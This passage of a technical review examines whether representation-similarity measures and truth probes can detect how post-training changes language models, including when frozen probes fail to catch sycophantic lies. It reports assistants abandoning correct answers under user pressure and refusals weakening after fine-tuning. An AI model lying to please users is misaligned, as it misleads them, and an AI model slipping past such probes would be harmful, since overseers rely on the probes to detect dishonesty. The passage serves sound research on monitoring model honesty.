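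CCA ranks the two changes correctly in this small example. The style change is an invertible linear map, so the score stays at 1. Deleting truth leaves one correlation of 1 and one of 0, which average 0.5. But in a model with 8,192 dimensions, losing one dimension would lower the average by only about 0.0001. The score would also stay at 1 if training shrank the truth axis a thousandfold without deleting it. SVCCA would not detect the deletion, because style accounts for just over 99% of the variance and the usual threshold would discard truth before the comparison.

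Weighting by variance suits the problem CKA was designed to solve. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image-recognition networks of the same design from different random starting weights and tried to match each layer to its counterpart in another network. Linear CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time, compared with 10.6% or less for two versions of CCA. The networks shared their high-variance axes and differed more in the rest. But a truth direction may account for little of the variance, especially when the statements cover many topics and styles. Choosing statements that differ in little except truth would make CKA more sensitive to that direction.

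### When a rotation matters

In the two-axis model, each activation is (s, t), where s is style and t is truth. If post-training rotates every activation by 90 degrees, (s, t) becomes (−t, s). The distances and angles between statements stay the same, so CKA is still 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0. But a frozen probe that read truth from the second entry now reads style instead, and if style is unrelated to truth, its AUROC falls to 0.5.

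The rotation's effect on honesty depends on the weights in later layers. Suppose a later layer scores statements by multiplying the activation by the weights (0, 1), which gives t. If those weights stay the same after the rotation, the result is s, and the layer scores statements by their style. If the weights rotate too, to (−1, 0), the result is still t and the model behaves as before. Kornblith and colleagues give the general rule that the output stays the same if the activations change from X to XA and the next weights change from W to A⁻¹W, because XA · A⁻¹W = XW. Measures that use only the activations therefore cannot distinguish a harmless rotation from one that makes the model's answers unreliable.

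Ignoring rotation is reasonable when comparing two networks trained separately, because the order of their neurons is arbitrary. But a base model and its post-trained copy share coordinates, so a rotation between them is a real change. All later layers read the same activation vector, so a large rotation would be harmless only if those layers adjusted to it together, which seems unlikely in a short fine-tuning run.

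Comparing the Procrustes distance with the plain distance ‖X − Y‖, which allows no rotation, shows how much of the difference is due to rotation. In the 90-degree example, the plain distance is about 1.4 times ‖X‖ and the Procrustes distance is 0, so the whole difference is a rotation.

Measures that ignore rotation can also miss differences in what individual neurons do. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained 20 ordinary networks to recognise handwritten digits and 20 others with an extra objective that made neurons specialise in particular digits. Both groups were about 98.5% accurate. Average CKA with the ordinary networks was 0.976 for both groups, and RSA and Procrustes scores did not differ significantly either. But on heavily blurred digits, the specialised networks were right 28.2% of the time and the ordinary ones 31.8%.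 This small gap shows that networks with the same similarity scores can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that the choice of measure matters less for hard tasks. They prove that if a linear map links two networks at two adjacent layers, and the task uses every neuron, then the individual neurons must also match. The theorem applies only to networks that solve the same task and have no spare capacity. It is little reassurance here, since large language models probably have plenty of spare capacity and post-training changes the task.

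### Measures aimed at one concept

RSA, CKA, Procrustes distance and CCA compare whole representation spaces. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that the Procrustes distance, after suitable normalisation, sets upper and lower limits on the average difference in what linear decoders can extract from two representations. The average is taken over many possible decoding tasks, and telling true from false is only one of them. Two models can therefore be close on average and still differ greatly in what a linear decoder can extract about truth.

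Concept-specific measures start from labelled true and false statements. The cosine between the two models' truth directions shows whether the direction has turned. Ying and colleagues also use a version called the Mahalanobis cosine, which accounts for the spread of the activations. Transferring a frozen probe to the fine-tuned model tests whether the old direction still separates true statements from false ones. The cross-validated Mahalanobis distance estimates how far apart the two classes are relative to their spread, which shows how well the best linear probe could do in each model.

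The made-up models show how the two kinds of measure differ. Suppose true statements average 0.8 on the truth axis and false ones −0.8, with a variance of 0.36 around each average. The total variance is then 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, as before. If the values follow bell curves, a probe along this axis has an AUROC of about 0.97.

| Measure | Truth deleted | One style axis cut from 100 to 10 | Everything rotated by 90° |
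|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.99995 | 0.61 | 1 |
| Procrustes angle | 6° | 31° | 0° |
| Average canonical correlation | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine between truth directions | No direction left | 1 | 0 |
| AUROC of frozen probe | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.5 |
| AUROC of refitted probe | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Squared separation relative to spread (7.1 in the base model) | 0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

Of the two probes, only the refitted one distinguishes deleted truth from rotated truth. The style change affects none of the concept-specific measures, but only because truth and style are uncorrelated in this example. A real probe usually picks up some style too, so a change in style can alter its scores.

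Two refitted probes with the same AUROC may still disagree about individual statements. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) developed a measure of this kind of disagreement in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*. They fit a separate classifier to each system, score every image by its position along the classifier's direction, and correlate the two sets of scores. They compute the correlation within each class, because scores pooled across classes would correlate whenever both classifiers work. The correlation was 0.57 between two monkeys, but averaged 0.29 between the monkeys and 43 image-recognition networks.

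If this measure were applied to truth, a low correlation among the false statements would suggest that the two models represent different falsehoods as plausible, but it could also mean that the probes are noisy. To correct for noise, Qian and colleagues split each system's neurons into two halves, fit a classifier to each half, and divide the correlation between systems by the correlation between halves of the same system.

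## How well do similarity scores pick out changes that matter?

To be useful for studying honesty, a similarity measure needs to be sensitive, meaning its score changes when a model's function changes, and specific, meaning its score stays about the same when the function does. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested common measures for both properties in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They measured function separately, as the accuracy of a probe or of a whole model, and checked whether the similarity scores changed with it.

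### Sensitivity and specificity in BERT

Most of these experiments used BERT, an early language model from Google. To test specificity, the researchers compared pairs of BERT models with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Such models behave similarly, so a measure should give their corresponding layers high similarity scores. A weighted version of CCA failed because it placed layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own model. CKA correctly placed the two seventh layers closer to each other than to layers 4 or 10. Procrustes distance could distinguish layers only when they were four or five apart.

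To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted axes from BERT's last layer, starting with those that had the least variance. After each step, they fitted a probe to tell positive from negative film reviews. They counted a measure as detecting the damage once its distance exceeded the distance between two models with different starting weights. CKA detected nothing until 97% of the axes were gone, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing would give 50%). Procrustes distance detected the damage when 85% of the axes were gone and accuracy was 70%, and weighted CCA detected it when 55% were gone and accuracy was 75%.

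The test puts CKA at a disadvantage by deleting the low-variance axes first, since CKA gives those axes little weight. But a truth direction may well have low variance, so the test is fair for research on honesty.

The researchers then combined both tests in a single number. They took the most accurate model in a set as a reference and measured how far every other model was from it in representation and in accuracy. The number is the rank correlation between these two distances, which is 1 if the similarity measure orders the models exactly by their difference in accuracy.

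| What differed between the models | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | Weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed | Matching questions to answers (probe) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Deleted axes and pretraining seed | Film reviews (probe) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
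| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The experiment with fine-tuning seeds is the closest to post-training. It used 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, fine-tuned identically except for the random seed. The copies were about equally accurate on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Similarity scores calculated from ordinary pairs alone still predicted some of this variation. That is encouraging, because researchers comparing a base model with an assistant can never test every kind of prompt. But the same measures were almost useless on antonyms and numbers. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little there, or that two sources of randomness are harder to account for than one.

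### More measures, more models

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to 24 measures, six tests, and models for text, images and graphs. Two of the tests check whether scores follow differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. A third checks whether nearby layers of one model look more similar than distant ones. The other three use groups of models trained differently, for example on correct or random labels, and check whether models look more similar within a group than between groups. No measure did well on everything. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

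CKA ranked first for language but did poorly on the test most relevant to honesty. The researchers added an artificial feature to the training texts that revealed the right label more reliably for some groups of models than for others. A model that learns this shortcut resembles an assistant that has learned to repeat the user's opinion instead of recalling the fact. In BERT models trained on film reviews, CKA scored 0.38 at distinguishing same-group pairs of models from different-group pairs, where 1 is perfect, and no measure scored above 0.64. In a set of image models, CKA scored 1. A measure that separates models using different features in one field can therefore largely fail to do so in another.

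Small choices in preparing the data also mattered. Two versions of Procrustes distance differ only in whether the researcher first rescales both tables to the same overall size. On BERT models trained with random labels, the version without rescaling scored 0.86 and the version with rescaling scored 0.49. The scale of the activations evidently carried information about how these models had been trained, so discarding it isn't always safe.

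*From Layers to Networks* (Khandaita and Gerken, 2026) compared results for a set of BERT models and a set of SmolLM2 models, which are newer and have 1.7 billion parameters. The models in each set differed only in their random seeds. CKA's correlation with differences in accuracy was −0.06 for BERT and 0.48 for SmolLM2, so its success with one language model is weak evidence that it will work with another.

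Khandaita and Gerken also proposed a version of CKA that compares several layers at once. It turns the similarities between examples in each layer into the probabilities of a random walk, then multiplies these probabilities to combine the layers. It reached 0.43 for BERT and 0.58 for SmolLM2. On Ding and colleagues' hardest tests, it raised the best correlation from 0.24 to 0.41 for antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 for numbers. However, the best choice of layers depended on the test, so someone studying a new model would not know in advance which to use. Layers spread through the whole network worked best for differences in accuracy, and the deepest layers worked best for differences in predictions.

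Neither benchmark compares a base model with an assistant or tests truthfulness. Most of their text models are also far smaller than current assistants. The results are good evidence that similarity measures can miss important changes, but they can't show how often this happens in post-training.

### High scores from too few examples

CKA can be high for two models that have nothing in common. For two unrelated tables of random numbers, each with n rows and d columns, an approximation that Murphy and colleagues quote simplifies to

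CKA ≈ d / (d + n + 1)

With 8,192 entries per activation, 1,000 statements would give a score of about 0.89, 10,000 would give 0.45, and 100,000 would give 0.08. Real activations vary mainly along a limited number of axes, so the effect is usually smaller, but it doesn't disappear. Murphy and colleagues compared image-recognition networks with magnetic recordings of people's brains. Standard CKA gave the same scores whether the recordings were in the right order or shuffled, so the scores didn't depend on which image a person had seen. Debiased CKA gave zero for shuffled recordings.

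Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, developed a correction that works for any similarity measure. It has four steps:

1. Shuffle the rows of one table, so that each statement in one model is paired with a random statement in the other.
2. Calculate the similarity score, and repeat this with many different shuffles.
3. Find a threshold τ that only a small share of the shuffled scores exceed, such as 5%.
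4. Set the real score s to 0 if it is below τ, and otherwise rescale it so that a perfect score is still 1, for example as (s − τ) / (1 − τ).

If τ is 0.89, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.06/0.11, or about 0.55.

The method also corrects for searching through layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, so the highest score will be high partly by luck. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeat the whole search for each shuffle and use the highest score each time. Post-training doesn't change the number or order of the layers, so a researcher can compare each layer only with its counterpart. But if the researcher then reports only the layer where the two models differ most, that layer's score will be low partly by luck.

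These corrections can overturn a conclusion. Earlier studies reported that networks become more similar as they grow, even when some process images and others text. After calibration, this trend largely disappeared for measures such as CKA, but the networks were still similar in which examples they placed close together.

Permutation calibration is less helpful for post-training because it tests only whether two representations are related at all. An assistant starts from the base model's weights, so its representations and the base model's will almost certainly pass. The harder problem is deciding whether they differ more than they would after any similar fine-tuning, which requires control runs on neutral data rather than shuffling.

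Scores also become more stable with more examples. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between image models stabilised at about 10,000 images, and a version that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000. A score based on a few hundred true and false statements may therefore be unreliable, even after debiasing.

### Similarity that comes from the inputs

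Two sentences about Paris share words, so they will probably be close together in the early layers of almost any language model. This raises the similarity score between two models even if they process the sentences differently.

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* reports first-layer CKA scores for two pairs of image-recognition networks, calculated using 20 images. One pair consisted of a pretrained network and a version of it fine-tuned on other images. The other consisted of two copies of the same pretrained network with large random numbers added to all their weights, which destroyed what they had learned. The ruined pair scored higher (0.99) than the pretrained and fine-tuned pair (0.95).

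The correction works on the table K of similarities between every pair of images within a network. The researchers made the same kind of table from the raw images, K₀, and subtracted as much of it as regression could explain:

K′ = K − αK₀

Here α is the number for which αK₀ best fits K. With the corrected tables, CKA fell to 0.43 for the ruined pair and 0.72 for the fine-tuned pair, so the fine-tuned pair now scored higher, as expected. With only twenty images, small-sample bias may also have raised the original scores.

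A larger test used 50 pairs of trained networks and checked whether each pair scored higher than random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, corrected CKA identified all 50 pairs. Uncorrected CKA identified either none or 28% of them, depending on how the researchers made the random networks. From the fifth block on, neither version identified more than 4%. So the correction helps mainly in early layers, and something else must cause the failure in later ones.

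For language models, a researcher would need to measure input similarity by something other than raw pixels, such as shared words. A simpler precaution is to use pairs of statements that differ in truth but share all but one word, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia". This leaves less room for differences in wording, topic and length to dominate the score.

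### Low scores for models that do the same thing

Other errors push scores down. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, studied what happens when researchers record only some of the neurons in each system. Suppose both systems have the same intrinsic dimensionality γ, roughly the number of axes along which their activity varies substantially, and the researchers record Q neurons from each. The version of CKA that corrects only for the number of stimuli then multiplies the true value by about

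1 / (1 + (γ − 1)/Q)

With γ = 300 and Q = 200, two perfectly aligned systems score about 0.40. Chun and colleagues derived an estimator that also corrects for the missing neurons. Researchers can record every entry of a language model's activations, so they have this problem only if they save a random subset to reduce storage.

Noise that the rest of the model doesn't use can have a similar effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives an upper limit on the CKA between two representations that are identical except that one contains strong extra noise. If the shared part has k dimensions and there are P examples, CKA cannot be much higher than √(k/P), which is 0.1 for 10 shared dimensions and 1,000 examples. A probe that ignores the noise would work equally well on both representations.

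Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, analysed how CKA responds to simple transformations, such as moving some of the examples together in one direction. They found that a few outliers can be enough to lower the score, and that CKA is also sensitive to changes that leave the classes just as easy to separate with a linear classifier.

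If activations for 1,000 statements are spread evenly over 10 dimensions, and post-training moves only one of them, in a new direction and by about 32 times the typical activation length, CKA falls from 1 to about 0.30. A truth probe would still classify the other 999 statements exactly as before. Repeating the calculation without the few largest activations would show that a single outlier caused the drop.

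Davari and colleagues also altered representations deliberately, and could often change the CKA score a lot with little effect on the model's behaviour. They had to search for such alterations, so this doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. But it does mean that a CKA score alone, high or low, is weak evidence of whether behaviour has changed.

### When similar representations imply similar behaviour

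Better statistics cannot remove all of these problems, because representation and behaviour are only loosely connected in theory. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, define the two kinds of similarity in the same terms. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the activations of two models, and let Y be something to predict from them, such as whether a statement is true. The models are functionally similar for Y if neither set of activations adds any information about Y to the other:

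I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0

Here I(A; B | C) is the information that A gives about B when C is already known. Representational similarity is the same condition with the entire input in place of Y. It implies functional similarity for every Y that follows from the input, because two models with the same information about the entire input also have the same information about any such Y. The reverse doesn't hold, because two models can both keep the information about truth while discarding different details of style.

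The theorem applies only when the information is exactly equal, and a CKA of 0.99 doesn't establish that. It also describes what the best possible readout could extract, and an assistant's later layers may not use that information.

Similarity also depends on how powerful the readout is. Almudévar and Ortega point out that two representations can be different under a simple classifier but equivalent under a more flexible one. If post-training changed the representation of truth from a straight line to a curve in activation space, a linear probe could fail to detect it, while the model's later layers might still be able to use it.

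Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far representations in two-layer linear networks can differ while behaviour stays the same. The second layer can compensate for changes in the first, as in Kornblith and colleagues' rule, so the hidden representation is almost entirely free to vary. To illustrate this, they took a network that sorts items into a hierarchy and arranged its item representations in the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved the task perfectly.

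If a network must keep working when small random errors affect its weights, its representation has to reflect the structure of the task and can vary only by rotation and reflection. Requiring good performance on new data or resistance to noisy inputs does not impose this constraint. Simulations of nonlinear networks agreed with the analysis, but nobody has established how closely large language models follow it.

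Even a very restricted change can alter similarity scores. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four neurons that represent a direction on a circle, with preferred directions 90° apart. If the neurons prefer 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, each of these four directions activates one neuron, and any two responses have a dot product of 0. If all four preferences shift by 45°, each direction activates two neurons, and the dot product for neighbouring directions rises to 0.5. CKA between the two sets of responses to these four directions is only about 0.82, even though a linear readout recovers the direction perfectly from either set.

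The two codes are equivalent only for tasks that treat all directions alike. True and false statements have no obvious symmetry of this kind, so the example proves the problem is possible but doesn't suggest that it is common in language models.

### What a score between a base model and its assistant can support

Suppose a researcher gives the same 10,000 statements, as plain text, to a base model and its assistant version, and finds a debiased CKA of 0.99 at some layer. The two models then arrange the statements in nearly the same way along the axes with the most variance, so post-training has not reorganised the layer as a whole. But the encoding of truth may still have been lost, because the score can be 0.99 even when post-training has completely removed an axis with about 14% as much variance as a single dominant one. The assistant may also answer differently from the base model, since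 later layers may have changed.

Suppose the score is 0.70. If it stays there when the researcher removes outliers and repeats the measurement on random subsets, a high-variance feature of the representations has probably changed. That feature could be truth, tone, topic or the expected length of the answer. Most of the drop comes from the helpfulness data if a control run on neutral data gives 0.95, but very little does if the control gives 0.72.

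The data for a control run should match the main run's data in both amount and noise. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on separate samples of noisy data and measured how closely their representations agreed. In their linear model, when signal and noise are equally strong, the correlation between what two networks learn is 0.5 with twice as many examples as input dimensions, and 0.9 with ten times as many. A control run with less data or noisier labels could therefore differ from the main run for reasons unrelated to helpfulness. Networks that performed better didn't always agree more closely, so a low score is no evidence that post-training made the model worse.

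Low similarity scores are still useful for choosing which layers to examine with truth-specific measures, but a high score is a poor reason to skip a layer.

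## Does the direction that separates true from false statements survive post-training?

Du and colleagues tested this in three versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1: the base model, a Tülu 3 model whose only post-training was SFT, and Meta's instruct model. They also compared the base and instruct versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. In both families, the base model's truth direction worked about as well in the instruct model as the instruct model's own direction.

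### Moving a probe from the base model to the assistant

The researchers computed each truth direction as a difference in means, at the 12th layer in Llama and the 13th in Mistral. They chose these layers by causal tracing. They ran a model on a true and a false statement that differed only in their subject, copied one activation from the true statement's run into the false one's, and checked whether the verdict moved from FALSE towards TRUE. The directions from the three Llama models had high cosine similarity.

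They then tested the directions as probes on six sets of simple statements. Each probe learned its direction from five sets and classified the sixth, so it could not rely on the topic. The table gives the probes' accuracy for Llama in per cent.

| Statements about | Base probe on base model | Base probe on instruct model | Instruct probe on instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 81.06 | 95.91 | 94.65 |
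| Spanish words | 97.16 | 98.94 | 95.18 |
| Where inventors lived | 92.72 | 92.18 | 88.73 |
| Classes of animals | 97.20 | 96.46 | 98.75 |
| Symbols of elements | 92.02 | 95.13 | 96.18 |
| Scientific facts | 77.05 | 80.86 | 82.47 |

On the instruct model, the base probe did better than the instruct probe on three sets and worse on the other three, and its accuracy was 0.6 percentage points higher on average. In Mistral, the base probe's average advantage was 1.9 points. A frozen probe can beat a refitted one because both are tested on an unfamiliar topic. Most of the gaps are probably noise, since 2.3 points on the animal set is about four statements out of 164.

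In the first two columns, the same base probe classifies 81% of the city statements correctly in the base model and 96% in the instruct model. Either true and false statements lie further apart along this direction after post-training, or the probe's threshold separates them better. AUROC could distinguish these two explanations, unlike accuracy.

Du and colleagues also tried an SFT version of Mistral but dropped it because its results were no better than guessing. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because fine-tuning might have caused that failure.

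Steering gave the same result as the probes. The researchers showed each model four labelled examples, a new statement and the words "This statement is:", then added the truth direction to the activations or subtracted it. Let P be the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. For false statements, they measured the effect as

effect = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

The effect is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the model comes to give TRUE a probability of 1 for the false statements. If P rises from −0.8 to 0.7, for example, the effect is 1.5/1.8, or 0.83. A matching formula covers steering from TRUE to FALSE. In the instruct Llama, the base model's direction had effects between 0.66 and 0.90 on the six sets, all within 0.04 of those of the instruct model's own direction. In Mistral, the effects of the two directions differed by at most 0.02. These results are stronger evidence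 than the probe accuracies, because they show that the later layers of the instruct model still respond to the base model's direction.

However, compatibility may hold only from the base model to the post-trained ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers copied activations that carried a fact between models. Copying from the base model into a post-trained one almost always worked, but the reverse often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and develops new ones. They ran their truth tests only from the base model to the post-trained ones, so they could have missed an additional encoding of truth that the base model lacks.

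### Refusal as a contrast

These results would be uninformative if the method always found that directions transfer, so Du and colleagues applied a similar method to refusal, which post-training teaches deliberately. They subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, and chose the layer and token position where the direction worked best. Removing the direction from the activations should make a model stop refusing, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests. The table gives the share of requests that the instruct Llama refused.

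| Source of the direction | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Instruct model | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| SFT model | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| Base model | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect, so the method can detect when a direction does not transfer. But this doesn't show that post-training rotated an existing refusal direction, because the base model had little refusal behaviour to begin with. It refused only 21% of harmful requests, and removing its own direction lowered that only to 17%. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found that the refusal direction of a small OLMo assistant partly matches the changes in activations that training on refusals causes. Truth differs from refusal because the base model already separates true statements from false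 ones.

The comparison between truth and refusal is also uneven. For refusal, the post-trained models used their official chat templates while the base model used an improvised one, and the researchers took the Llama directions from different token positions in each version. These choices may explain some of the difference between the directions. The result also varied between models. Removing the base direction cut refusals of harmful requests only from 0.98 to 0.87 in the instruct version of Gemma 2, but from 0.85 to 0.13 in a small Qwen model. Du and colleagues count Qwen as another failed transfer, but for harmful requests, removing the base direction had most of the effect of removing the model's own direction.

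### Why a working probe does not mean a stable direction

Truth is decodable if some direction separates true statements from false ones. That direction is stable if it separates them both before and after post-training. A probe refitted after post-training tests only decodability, because it can find a different direction from the original.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) examines the direction that separates reasoning from memorisation in a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and in a version that another developer had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Nabi computed the direction in each model as the difference between its mean activations on 200 mathematics problems and on 200 factual recall questions. The cosine similarity between the two models' directions averaged 0.453 across the 28 layers and fell to 0.17 in the middle ones, but a refitted probe still separated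 the two groups with an AUROC of 1.0.

The perfect AUROC is less impressive than it seems, because a classifier given only the words of each prompt reached 0.991. A refitted probe would have succeeded on almost any representation that encoded vocabulary. Nabi also did not test a frozen probe, so the study doesn't show how well the old direction would have performed.

A simple calculation gives an idea of the likely loss. Suppose the activations for each class follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, and the class averages are s standard deviations apart. If training rotates the line between the averages by an angle θ, a frozen probe sees a separation of only s · cos θ, and

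AUROC = Φ(s · cos θ / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. In the two-axis example used earlier to compare similarity measures, s was about 2.67, which gives an AUROC of 0.97 before any rotation. A rotation of 35° lowers the frozen probe's AUROC only to 0.94, but a cosine of 0.453, or about 63°, lowers it to 0.80.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found this tolerance for moderate rotations in real models, using probes for harmful requests. Both the safe and the unsafe test prompts contained alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos fitted probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, an instruct model and a model fine-tuned on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.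 The direction between safe and unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, while the probes' AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on a second set of prompts.

This study also measured 38 directions unrelated to safety, a control that Du and colleagues' work lacks. In the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, these directions rotated by about as much as the safety direction, so the rotation was a general effect of the training and not a change in how the models represented harm. The direction for whether a prompt looks like a test of the model rotated a little more. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.72 between the base and post-trained directions in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and 0.83 in a 32-billion-parameter one, or angles of about 44° and 34°.

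The assumption of equal spread is unrealistic because activations vary much more along some axes than others. A small rotation towards an axis with a lot of variation unrelated to truth can harm a probe more than a large rotation towards an axis with little. Ying and colleagues measured how well cosine similarity predicts whether a probe for one kind of truth works on another. Plain cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in AUROC, while the Mahalanobis cosine, which accounts for the activations' spread, explained 98%. A low plain cosine between the truth directions of a base model and its assistant is therefore weak evidence that a frozen probe will fail, and researchers can test the probe directly.

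When the frozen probe does fail, fitting a new one shows how much of the loss is recoverable. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning on coding tasks, while a refitted probe's score fell to 0.792. Refitting recovered about half of the loss, so that part of the information was still linearly readable but in a different form. The rest may have been lost or may no longer be readable by a linear probe.

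Reinforcement learning does not always move activations this much. When Tsatsos checked models trained only by reinforcement learning, the cosine between matching activations before and after training was at least 0.9998, compared with about 0.49 for the last layer in Nabi's study. Nabi did not train the second model and could not link the difference to particular training settings, so 0.453 is a poor guide to what reinforcement learning usually does.

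### Emotions as a comparison

Developers intend post-training to change refusal. Emotions are a useful comparison because a model learns about them, like truth, from ordinary text. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) gave twelve models short passages about 20 emotions and a neutral state, and averaged the activations for each. After subtracting the overall average, Jeong compared each base model with its instruct version using representational similarity analysis (RSA) with cosine distance.

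The correlation was 0.918 to 0.985 in five model families with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, but only 0.190 in the sixth, Gemma 3 with 1 billion. Jeong suggests that post-training may reorganise only representations that are still immature, but this one case is weak evidence. The base Gemma model's activations all pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.997 even between unrelated sentences. Its emotion distances also correlated at only about 0.2 with those of every other model, so they were probably mostly noise.

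The high correlations support the view that post-training usually preserves existing concepts. But this measure ignores rotation, so the correlations do not show that any emotion's direction stayed the same. They also depend on extracting the activations in the same way from both models. When Jeong changed eight details of a different extraction method, including the layer, the token position and the use of a chat template, the correlation between two measurements of the same model fell to 0.02 or 0.03 in both models tested.

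Models that arrange emotions similarly can still differ in honesty. The distances between emotions in one Qwen assistant had a correlation of 0.81 with those in one Llama assistant. But when a user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the Qwen assistant abandoned its correct answer in eight of ten scenarios, while the Llama assistant did so in two.

### How far the truth result extends

Du and colleagues found that a direction at one layer survives post-training. This direction separates short factual statements by truth and can flip a model's TRUE or FALSE verdict. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, show that such a direction may not work well on more complex statements, even within one instruct model. They fitted probes to statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." On similar statements with five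 cities, these probes had an AUROC of 0.57, although a probe fitted to the five-city statements reached 0.82. Probes also transferred poorly to arithmetic with several steps. If a probe for simple facts does not work on harder claims before any further training, its survival is little evidence of how post-training affects the way a model represents the truth of those claims.

The choice of layer matters too. Poulis and colleagues found that layer 12 of the instruct Llama is in transition, with part of the separation between true and false statements still depending on whether a statement contains "not". Du and colleagues measured at about this layer but left negated statements out of their transfer tests, so the surviving direction may partly be one that would reverse on negated statements.

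The wording around a statement can change the truth direction more than post-training seems to. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts, the direction became almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statements. Du and colleagues describe their prompts in two ways. In their main text, they compute the direction with four labelled examples in the prompt, so the activation comes just before the word TRUE or FALSE. In their appendix, they compute it from bare statements. If the main text is accurate, the direction may partly encode the next word, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that a truth probe at that position can follow the expected answer instead of the truth. If the appendix is accurate, a direction from bare statements controlled verdicts in a quite different prompt, which the next word alone could not easily explain.

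A chat template may be less of a problem. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied a truth probe fitted on plain text to statements inside a chat template. The scores shifted by a constant, but the direction still separated true from false statements.

However, a probe can still work at one position in a prompt after fine-tuning but fail at another. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied assistants fine-tuned on harmless data, which sometimes weakened their refusals. Frozen and refitted probes for harmful requests both kept their full separation at the request itself. But in the models with weakened refusals, at the last template token before the answer, the frozen probe kept only 38% of its separation and the refitted probe 67%. Testing only at the request would have shown no change, even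 though these models had become more willing to comply. Du and colleagues also read truth at a single position, so their result doesn't show whether the same information reaches the point where an assistant begins its answer.

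## Does training change how lying to please the user relates to other falsehoods?

A truth direction can survive post-training and still fail to detect a model's sycophantic lies. Factual probes did little better than guessing on such answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama assistant. To test whether post-training caused this, Ying and colleagues repeated the test on base models. Factual probes detected sycophantic lies better in those models, and the researchers concluded that post-training moves the representation of sycophantic lying away from that of other falsehoods. The change is modest, and their method doesn't rule out other explanations.

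### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

The factual probes came from true and false statements of five kinds:

- Definitional: "A triangle has three sides."
- Empirical: Paris is the capital of France.
- Logical: if a = b and b = c, then a = c.
- Fictional: "Peter Pan can fly."
- Ethical: a short description of an action, followed by a verdict that it is or is not wrong.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the first four kinds, about 1,200 statements each, and the ethical examples came from an existing dataset. Each of Gemini's statements appeared as the studied model's own reply to "Please tell me a fact." The probes were logistic regressions on the average activation over the reply. In the 70-billion-parameter assistant, a probe fitted to any one kind of truth worked well on the other four.

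The researchers paired each sycophantic lie with an honest answer to the same question, keeping the expert biography the same. In the honest case, the user favoured the model's own first answer and the model repeated it. The model agreed with the user in both cases, so a probe could not distinguish the lies from the honest answers just by detecting agreement.

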